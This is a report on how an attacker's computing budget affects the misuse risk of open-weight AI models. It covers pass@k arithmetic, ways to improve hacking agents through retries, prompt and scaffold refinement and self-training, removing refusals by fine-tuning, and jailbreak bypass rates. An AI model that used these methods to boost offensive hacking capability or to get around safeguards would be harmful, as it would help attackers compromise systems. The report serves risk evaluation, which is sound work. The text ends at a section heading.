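# Accounting for an attacker's inference budget when judging the misuse risk of small open-weight AI models

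## What an attacker can do with downloaded weights and computing time

Developers and government testers judge an AI model's misuse risk partly by giving it tasks that a malicious user might want done, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and recording how often it succeeds. The success rate depends on how much computing they allow. A model may fail in one short run at a task it would complete if it ran for days.

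If a model solves a dangerous task on 1% of its tries, an evaluator who tries once will almost certainly see a failure and may call the model safe. But a malicious user who tries the same task 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Some need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). "Small" here means a model that runs on consumer or single-server hardware, roughly one with under 30 billion parameters. Much of the recent evidence concerns a far larger model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has 750 billion parameters, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) by the security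 research firm Irregular. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 750 gigabytes. A 30-billion-parameter model in the same format takes up 30 gigabytes, and compressed to half that size it fits on a high-end gaming card. GLM-5.2's test scores are therefore weak evidence about small models. But making the weights public affects a developer's control in the same way at any size.

### What counts as a budget

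Inference means running a trained model. An inference budget is the amount of computing a user uses to run a model on one task, measured in attempts, chip-hours, dollars or tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or part of one.

Evaluators set very different budgets and measure them in different ways, so one evaluator's budget is hard to convert into another's. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It allowed 100 million tokens per run on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing long attacks. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set a limit of one million "weighted" tokens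 on each hacking puzzle, a count that includes every token the model wrote but steeply discounts those it read. For a set of tasks about exploiting browser flaws, it instead set a limit of 300 messages.

A large inference budget can cost little. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a 100-million-token run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight flagship. Neither is a small model. The same run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model of undisclosed size.

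### Three ways to spend it

The simplest way for an attacker to use a computing budget is to run the model more times on the same task. A language model picks each token partly at random, so attempts can differ, and one may succeed where another fails.

A user can also run longer attempts. A model that works as an agent takes a step, reads the result and decides on the next step, so with more tokens it can go further and recover from mistakes. One of AISI's ranges is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and plotted the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, another closed model, up to step 11 and then stalled. It is unclear from the curves whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or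 the ability to keep following a long plan. Similarly, in Irregular's own multi-stage scenarios, GLM-5.2 often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but did not finish any scenario.

The remaining use is to check answers and select among them. This needs a verifier, which is anything that shows whether an attempt worked, such as a program that runs or a second model that acts as judge. Without one, extra attempts are nearly worthless. An attacker who picks blindly from 300 answers, each with a 1% chance of being right, still has only a 1% chance of picking a right one. An unreliable verifier helps, but less than a reliable one. If a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts at the 1% task it accepts about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in six works. That rate may be tolerable when trying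 a wrong answer has no consequences, but it may be ruinous when each failure raises an alarm.

How well a model uses its budget also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. CAISI used a generic scaffold, a standard loop of reasoning and tool use. Modest changes in elicitation, the evaluator's wider effort to get a model's best performance, can also move a score. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores on those problems fell by 5–10%. AISI made no special effort at elicitation in its comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. An attacker with enough time can keep adjusting the scaffold long after the evaluation ends.

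### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Call *p* the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
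|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, an attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. A tenfold drop in *p* therefore requires ten times as many attempts, which may be an obstacle or may only add a night of computing. If *p* is exactly zero, the attacker will fail however many attempts they make.

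A short test cannot distinguish a small *p* from zero. If the true success rate is 1%, five attempts will all fail 95% of the time. Five failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45%. Even 200 straight failures are compatible with a rate of about 1.5%, at which 300 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. AISI's five-attempt design is reasonable for its purpose of comparing models by their averages over many tasks, but an evaluator who wants to rule out that a model can do a particular task needs many more attempts.

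The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. These assumptions suit a resettable environment, where the target returns to its starting state after each attempt, but not a live one, where a defender may notice the first intrusion and block further attempts. The formula also describes a single task. The average success rate over tasks of different difficulty follows a different curve as the number of attempts grows.

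Published results often report whether a model succeeded at least once, without a curve showing how success changes with the number of attempts. GLM-5.3, the flagship that followed GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This kind of score counts a scenario the model solved once by luck the same as one it solves every time, and it cannot fall as the evaluator adds attempts, so it is much more informative when reported with the number of attempts.

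In practice nobody knows *p*. An evaluator runs the task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and could simply put *c*/*n* into the formula. That shortcut gives too low a figure on average, because pass@k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that underestimates of *p* cost more than overestimates gain. The standard estimator avoids the bias by asking a counting question. If someone drew *k* of the *n* recorded attempts at random, how likely is it that the draw would contain no success? Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures, so

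estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an evaluator records 2 successes in 200 attempts and wants to estimate pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A random draw of 100 of the recorded attempts misses both successes with probability (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or about 25%, so the estimate is 75%. The shortcut, which puts the observed 1% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^100, gives 63%. Both estimates are noisy with only two successes, but over many repetitions with a true rate of 1%, the first method averages the correct 63%, while the shortcut averages about 55%.

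The estimator needs at least *k* recorded attempts, so 200 attempts are not enough to estimate pass@1,000. If *c* is zero, the estimate is zero for every *k*, which means only that the evaluator saw no success.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can limit how many requests a customer makes, ask who the customer is, screen questions and answers with a separate filter, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. If a customer attempts a dangerous task three hundred times, the provider's logs record every attempt. The provider can also change the model or withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and took it offline within days, after a US order restricted it for foreign nationals, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*.

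With downloaded weights the developer has none of these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters that was drawing over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but could not reach the copies that people already had. Nor can a developer see how many attempts those people make, or cap them. The only limits are hardware, electricity and patience. (Legitimate users value much the same things: AISI lists private hosting, and a model that no provider can alter or retire, among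 the benefits of open weights.)

A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the weights. Further training can still remove them, often easily in AISI's judgement. Casper and colleagues argue that a user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work laborious. Thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation. Further training can also add harmful skills. Evaluators who simulate this call it malicious fine-tuning.

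Some models hardly need their refusals removed. In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could be used for medicine or weapons). The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

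CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests its testers wrote, even when they added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing). But the model never refused on ten longer tasks in which it had to build working exploits, with no stated malicious purpose. These results are consistent with SaferAI's if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request sounds. An attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose, so SaferAI's result is probably the better guide to what an attacker would encounter. CAISI treats its refusal figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and did not modify the weights.

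When a model refuses only occasionally, an attacker can retry the request using slightly more of the inference budget. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts. An attacker with a large enough budget can also overcome refusals on hosted models, but the provider then has a chance to notice and fix the weakness.

Much therefore depends on the tests that come before release. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards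 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their finding is in line with what others expect of any open-weight release. If refusals will not last, evaluators have to judge the model by what it can do for someone who is free to keep trying.

Researchers disagree about what inference budget a developer should use to test a model before releasing its weights. Some would match the effort of a determined attacker. Others would publish results at many budgets, or calculate the dollar cost of each successful attack. Still others doubt that extra computing makes a weak model much more dangerous.

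## The case for testing a model the way an adaptive attacker would use it

In most tests of a model's hacking ability, the evaluator fixes the agent's model, scaffold and number of attempts in advance, then records the score. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that this measures the wrong thing, because an attacker whose agent fails will alter the agent and try again. They propose fixing the attacker's computing budget instead and measuring how much the agent can improve within it.

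In their view, hacking suits this kind of improvement because attackers can reliably check their results and have money at stake. A successful break-in gives access to new data, and a correctly decrypted message is readable, so the attacker usually knows at once what worked. Ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year, which can make a large computing bill worth paying. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes a similar attacker, who is skilled but short of human labour. This attacker wants the largest total profit from many different victims and does not need any particular one, and so can tolerate an agent that usually fails.

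Testers sometimes give a model several attempts at each task. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on 12 attempts per task, Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the UK and US government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 10 attempts of varying length, up to 100 steps. (All of these are closed models of undisclosed size.) But none of the testers let the agent revise its approach after a failure.

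### Two loops and five freedoms

Wei and colleagues describe a hacking agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model issues a command, reads the result, stores both in its memory and issues the next command, until it solves the task or reaches *N* rounds. The outer loop clears the memory and restarts the task, for up to *k* attempts in total. With *k* = 10 and *N* = 20, the agent can issue up to 200 commands. A single run of 200 rounds has the same limit and lets the agent build on what it has already found, but the agent may keep pursuing a bad idea that clearing its memory would remove.

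The attacker can use compute to run these loops during an attack or to build a better agent beforehand. Building a better agent takes more compute at the start, but it can help against every later target, while compute used during an attack helps against just one.

Wei and colleagues count five "degrees of freedom", or ways to improve the agent. Three of them use computing during the attack:

- Repeated sampling raises *k*. It works only if the attempts differ from one another.
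- More rounds of interaction raise *N*.
- Prompt refinement changes the instructions between attempts. The model reads the record of its latest failure and writes itself advice for the next try, at the cost of one extra model call.

The other two come before it:

- Self-training changes the weights. The attacker runs the agent on practice tasks that resemble the target, keeps the successful runs and trains the model further on them.
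- Workflow refinement changes the scaffold and leaves the weights alone. The model proposes a new procedure for the agent to follow, the attacker scores it on practice tasks, and the model uses the scores of all earlier versions to propose the next one.

In all five methods, the model improves itself without help from a stronger model, a human expert or the web. Wei and colleagues impose this rule because outside help would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the model. The model's own contribution matters for judging marginal risk, and also in court. Negligence in US law depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable. Wei suggests in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that the range of cheap modifications around a model is a better guide to what its developer could have foreseen than a single test score.

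### What remains when the target remembers

How many of these freedoms an attacker keeps depends on whether the target environment is resettable or live, which Wei and colleagues call "non-stateful" and "stateful". A resettable environment can be restored after a failed attempt, or exists in many identical copies, so a failed attempt uses only computing. For example, an attacker can repeatedly take apart a downloaded program or test guesses against a stolen list of scrambled passwords. In a live environment, a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the address that an attack came from. Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1 for live environments.

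| Freedom | When the attacker spends the computing | Resettable environment | Live environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | During the attack | Available | Lost |
| More rounds | During the attack | Available | Available, but the agent cannot undo a mistake |
| Prompt refinement | During the attack | Available | Lost |
| Self-training | Before the attack | Available | Available, on practice tasks |
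| Workflow refinement | Before the attack | Available | Available, on practice tasks |

The two are less distinct than they appear in the table. An attacker can scout a live target, build a copy and practise on it. Wei and colleagues imagine the practice tasks coming from such copies. An attacker who does not care which company to rob also gets a new first attempt at each one. How often either is possible in real attacks depends on the kind of harm.

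Active defence can make a live environment much harder to attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent an attacking agent built on a frontier model into simulated networks, with and without AI agents defending them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when nobody defended and none against the best defensive set-up. On a simulated corporate network, it still got past the defenders, but compromised 45% fewer machines and took three times as long as it did without them. Few real networks have defenders like these, so the experiment probably understates what an attacker could do today. The results support testing defended and undefended environments separately.

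### What eight hours of computing bought

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from 2024. At 32 billion parameters, it is at the upper end of what this report counts as small, which makes the study unusually relevant to small models. They ran the model in an existing scaffold after removing the option to give up.

The tasks were capture-the-flag security exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden string. They came from three benchmarks: InterCode CTF, from a competition for high-school students; NYU CTF, at university level; and Cybench, from professional competitions. Ten of InterCode's 100 tasks were unsolvable, for instance because a server no longer existed. The team divided the other 90 by difficulty into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. Those 36 were the only tasks on which it compared all five freedoms.

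In a single run of 20 rounds, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks. The team then tested how far each freedom could raise that figure within eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This cost less than $36 for the whole test set at Amazon's rental prices, or about a dollar per task. In a resettable environment, the best method raised the success rate from 58% to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. This increased the number of tasks solved from about 21 to more than 29.

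That comparison is between one attempt and many, so part of the gain comes from retrying. An attacker facing a live target would not get that part. The attacker could still raise *N*, but Wei and colleagues found no further improvement beyond 40 rounds, even when they allowed 80. The agent often repeated itself. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating the same output at round 5 and continued until the rounds ran out.

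Prompt refinement performed best, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it carries the highest risk of the five. They also warn evaluators that pass@k from plain resampling understates what an attacker can do, since even a very simple refinement method beats it. But the margin is small. After ten attempts, refinement had left an average of 6.70 of the 36 tasks unsolved, compared with 6.99 for plain resampling. The gap was widest after five attempts, at 0.86 of a task. The study's two averages for the unmodified agent, taken over different sets of runs, differ by more than that, at 16.20 and 15.08 unsolved tasks per run. Plain attempts are also quicker, so eight hours allow 33 of them but at most 15 refined ones. The evidence that retrying helps is strong, but the evidence that refinement beats plain retrying is weak, at least for this model and this simple method.

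Self-training shows a similar problem. The team trained the model on records of the 33 practice tasks that the agent completed in one run. They report that after five passes through these records, the model did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts at either set of tasks. Its attempts had become more alike, so retrying helped less. This matters to an attacker who can retry, because training that raises the chance of success on one try can lower it over many.

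But the study's own count of failures does not show the gain on single attempts. The original model left 16.2 test tasks unsolved per run, compared with 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. The agent also got stuck on one idea twice as often after ten passes, in 1.8 cases per run compared with 0.9 for the original model. So self-training did not clearly help where an attacker would most want it to, against a live target that allows only one attempt.

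Workflow refinement did better on single attempts. After two rounds of redesign, the number of unsolved tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2. The improvement came largely from eliminating two kinds of error. Failures from badly formatted commands fell from 2.9 tasks per run to none, and failures from submitting wrong flags fell from 1.3 to none, though the agent ran out of rounds more often. A careful evaluator would probably have fixed the formatting during ordinary elicitation. This supports Wei and colleagues' criticism of testing with an untuned agent, but it also suggests that the gain would be smaller if the evaluator started with a well-tuned one.

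### Easy tasks, few tasks and an old model

The 40% figure comes from exercises for teenagers. On the harder benchmarks the same agent solved very little, and longer runs barely changed that. Subtracting the failures that Wei and colleagues report from the size of each benchmark gives the average number of tasks solved in a single run:

| Benchmark | Level | Tasks | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
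|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF, test tasks | High school | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| NYU CTF | University | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Tripling the rounds from 10 to 30 gained about three and a half tasks on InterCode but only half a task on Cybench. Repeated sampling raised scores on all three benchmarks, with diminishing returns, but the team did not try the other three freedoms on the two harder ones. The study therefore does not show whether $36 would buy a similar improvement at a task that worries governments.

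Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still does much worse on hard tasks than on easy ones when run in a different scaffold. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on nearly the same benchmarks, with up to 40 rounds. It solved 68.1% of InterCode, the easier benchmark, but 4.7% of NYU CTF and 10.0% of Cybench. These scores are higher than the ones Wei and colleagues found at 20 rounds.

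The test set is also small. With only 36 tasks, a success rate of 81% could easily come out 13 points higher or lower on another 36 tasks of the same kind. The study's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The comparison between one attempt and ten is more reliable than the success rate itself, since both use the same tasks.

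The model that Wei and colleagues tested is also old. Their agent solved 6.5% of the Cybench benchmark in a single run. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that is not small, solved 76.1% of Cybench with a cap of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10, so it was still improving as its budget grew. A current model might gain less from retrying on InterCode, where it has little left to solve, and more on tasks that the 2024 model could not begin. Evaluators therefore should not apply the 40% figure to other models, though they can use the same method.

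### What outside help adds

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could give the agent a web browser, study its failures by hand or use more advanced training. They deliberately kept their estimate low by ruling out outside help, and later work suggests it may be very low.

Zhuo and colleagues supplied the kind of help that the rule excludes. They trained Qwen3-32B, a slightly newer open-weight model of the same size, on 486 successful runs by two much larger open-weight models, which were sometimes given published solutions as hints. Single-attempt success rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved, from 41.8% to 53.8% on InterCode and from 5.0% to 10.0% on Cybench. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to train such models on 9,464 synthetic runs without any working practice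 targets. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as theirs.

The contrast with self-training has a plausible explanation. A model can learn from its own successes only where it has some, and on hard tasks a weak model has almost none. A stronger model can supply them. If that is right, a test that lets a small model improve only by itself will be most misleading on the hardest tasks. But it also becomes harder to say what the small model's release added, since the attacker already had the stronger one. (The successes need some care. As *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out about this training method, a captured flag verifies the result and not the path to it, so a run that found a shortcut can end up in the training data beside one that found the flaw.)

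Better instructions can also help a model. In *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model of undisclosed size, revised its own instructions after practising on fewer than 200 tasks that involved reproducing real software vulnerabilities. Its success rate rose from 38% to 55%, compared with 49% for the larger GPT-5.4 without such preparation. No stronger model helped, but the revision used descriptions and patches of the practice vulnerabilities, which Wei and colleagues' rule would not allow.

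The instructions also worked when the team moved them between models. Instructions that GPT-5.4 had written for itself raised GPT-5.4-mini to 65%, ten points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's own instructions did. The method is close to prompt refinement, but it happens before the attack, so an attacker could use the finished instructions on a live target. It doesn't require a closed model, though the team did not test how much a small open-weight model would gain.

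### Testing until the results stop improving

Wei and colleagues recommend that a risk assessment, at a minimum, raise *k* and *N* until further attempts or rounds no longer improve the success rate, and that it publish the evidence of this saturation. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess the attacker's exact budget. If the success rate is flat from 50 attempts onward, it makes no difference whether the attacker can make 100 attempts or 1,000.

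The trouble is to recognise a flat curve. To describe how the average success rate *R* grows with the number of attempts, Wei and colleagues cite a formula from earlier research on repeated sampling:

*R* ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^(−*b*))

Here *a* is negative and *b* is positive. As *k* grows, *k*^(−*b*) shrinks towards zero and *R* climbs towards 100%, ever more slowly but without levelling off below it. Their InterCode counts for plain resampling, 58% at one attempt and 81% at ten, give *a* ≈ −0.54 and *b* ≈ 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 75% at five attempts, which matches what they observed. After the eighth attempt, each further one adds less than a percentage point, so an evaluator might reasonably stop there, at 79%. But the same curve reaches about 87% at 33 attempts and 92% at 100. These last two figures are extrapolations and may be wrong, but they show that "saturated" needs a stated rule,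 such as a gain of less than two points when the number of attempts doubles.

A curve that stays at zero does not show saturation either, because a model with a very low success rate may have no successes in a short test.

Even a real plateau may be caused by the scaffold rather than the model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, tested four open-weight models, none of them small, on capture-the-flag tasks, simulated break-ins and real web vulnerabilities. With a fixed scaffold, going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the average success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which looks like saturation by Wei and colleagues' standard. Fan and colleagues then let the scaffold change between attempts, with at most 16 attempts in total. After each failure, a model diagnosed what had gone wrong and rewrote parts of the scaffold, and the most promising versions went on to the next round.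 The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than with 16 fixed-scaffold attempts, and the method used 17.5% fewer tokens.

The gains were uneven. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, went from 24% to 64% on 33 break-in tasks, but gained only 5 points on 40 web vulnerability tasks that came with a description of the flaw. A simpler method, in which the agent keeps rewriting a page of notes about its target, is closer to Wei and colleagues' prompt refinement. Fan and colleagues report results for this method with Kimi K2.5, another very large model, on three benchmarks. It beat 16 plain attempts on two of them and lost on the third. This larger test gives stronger support than the original one to the idea that an agent can learn from its failures, but much depends on how it learns.

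If results plateau as *k* and *N* increase, an evaluator has reason to change the scaffold and test again before calling the plateau a limit of the model. No evaluator can try every scaffold, so the strength of a claim of saturation depends on what the evaluator varied.

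## The case for reporting capability at many budgets instead of one

An evaluator can test until results stop improving only if they stop at a budget the evaluator can afford. On AISI's short hacking tasks they did not. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving when their runs ended at 50 million tokens. (They are closed models of undisclosed size.)

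In *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, AISI prefers a capability curve, which plots success rate against inference budget, to a single score, which it says cannot describe what such a model can do. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more compute.

Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, took the same position in a 2026 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, because longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of models all use extra inference to improve performance.

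Wei and colleagues ask what a given attacker's budget would buy. A curve of capability against budget shows what many attackers could do, from someone with little money at the low end to a well-funded group at the high end.

### Successes that came after ten million tokens

AISI published its first evidence with Irregular in March 2026. Each tested frontier models on some of its own private hacking tasks, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a compaction tool that lets it keep track of a longer history within that limit, and Irregular did something similar.

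Before late 2025, models' success rates usually levelled off early as the token budget grew, because the models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If *B* is the budget in tokens and *R* the success rate, then

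*R* ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(*B*)

where *b* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would take 200 million. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually pass 100%, but within its range it is bad news for evaluators. Each further gain costs twice as much to find as the one before.

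Single runs were still cheap. At AISI's limit the average run cost about $10 and the dearest less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. An evaluator pays for many tasks and many repeats, whereas an attacker with one target in mind pays only for the runs against that target. (Irregular would turn such figures into a cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.)

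AISI lists several weaknesses in the study. The samples were big enough to show the trend but too small to estimate any success rate precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. All the tasks involved hacking, and work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested that the same growth might not appear in all software engineering.

### Seven benchmarks under one procedure

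McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested how far the pattern extends. They ran six models, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks outside hacking. They also reused AISI's data from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models, all closed.

The experiments used one ordinary scaffold and three simple interventions: a larger token budget, compaction, and permission to submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half. Each model ran five times per task under each condition.

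The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the level typical of published evaluations to the study's much larger one. Where typical budgets vary, the baseline is the highest of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
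| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect that starting point. When AISI instead measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens, it found an improvement of about 25% on software tasks. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because the team used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems.

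HealthBench is the clearest exception. Raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual level barely improved scores, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A model writing a program can run it, read the error and try something else, but a model answering a patient can't test its answer this way. McFadyen and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the difference, though they warn that the scaffold or the automated grading may also have contributed. Of the seven benchmarks, HealthBench is the closest to a request for expert advice, so evaluators should be cautious about assuming that findings about hacking also apply to misuse that consists mainly of advice.

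How the model spends its tokens also affects the score. Letting the model resubmit answers raised its success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when it learned which answers were wrong, but by only 9 when it did not. Ten short runs, counted as a success if any of them succeeded, did much better on Humanity's Last Exam than one long run with the same total budget (61% against 42%), but only slightly better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run.

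On the hacking benchmarks, the finding that all ten models were "still improving" at 50 million tokens depends on how improvement is defined. McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the success rate rose over the last doubling of the budget, convert this to a gain per tenfold increase, and say the curve has flattened if that gain is below one percentage point. A claim of saturation needs a stated rule like this, but this one is hard to meet. Each model made 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each), so two additional successes during the last doubling are enough to count as improvement. Some of these curves may therefore be rising very slowly.

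Differences between generations of models are larger and harder to dismiss. McFadyen and colleagues call a task "unlocked" if a model solves it in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Newer models unlocked more of the hacking tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The number of unlocked tasks improved most among the hardest ones. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

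*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) makes a distinction that may help explain the change. Some models improve with extra compute only up to the most they used on any one task in training. Others keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation and considers a more recent development. Tillman thinks it makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. The developer of a model with this property can't assume that the largest budget used in training is the most a user could usefully use.

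### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget does not affect all tasks equally. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, found the cheapest successful run on each by any model it had data for, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*c*, with *c* between about 0.7 and 1.0

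Under the fitted trend, doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. These figures come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs alone cannot explain the pattern. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Those estimates grow faster than the fitted trend, so they give only a sense of scale. Individual tasks also varied widely around the trend.

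If the relationship holds, a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a risk assessment most needs to cover. No model AISI tested finished its 20-hour, 32-step range with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated the test.

The limit also distorts a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. AISI's version is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its short hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend among frontier models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the time horizon doubled in less than two-thirds of the time. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would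 have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

### Fifteen hours on a hardened network

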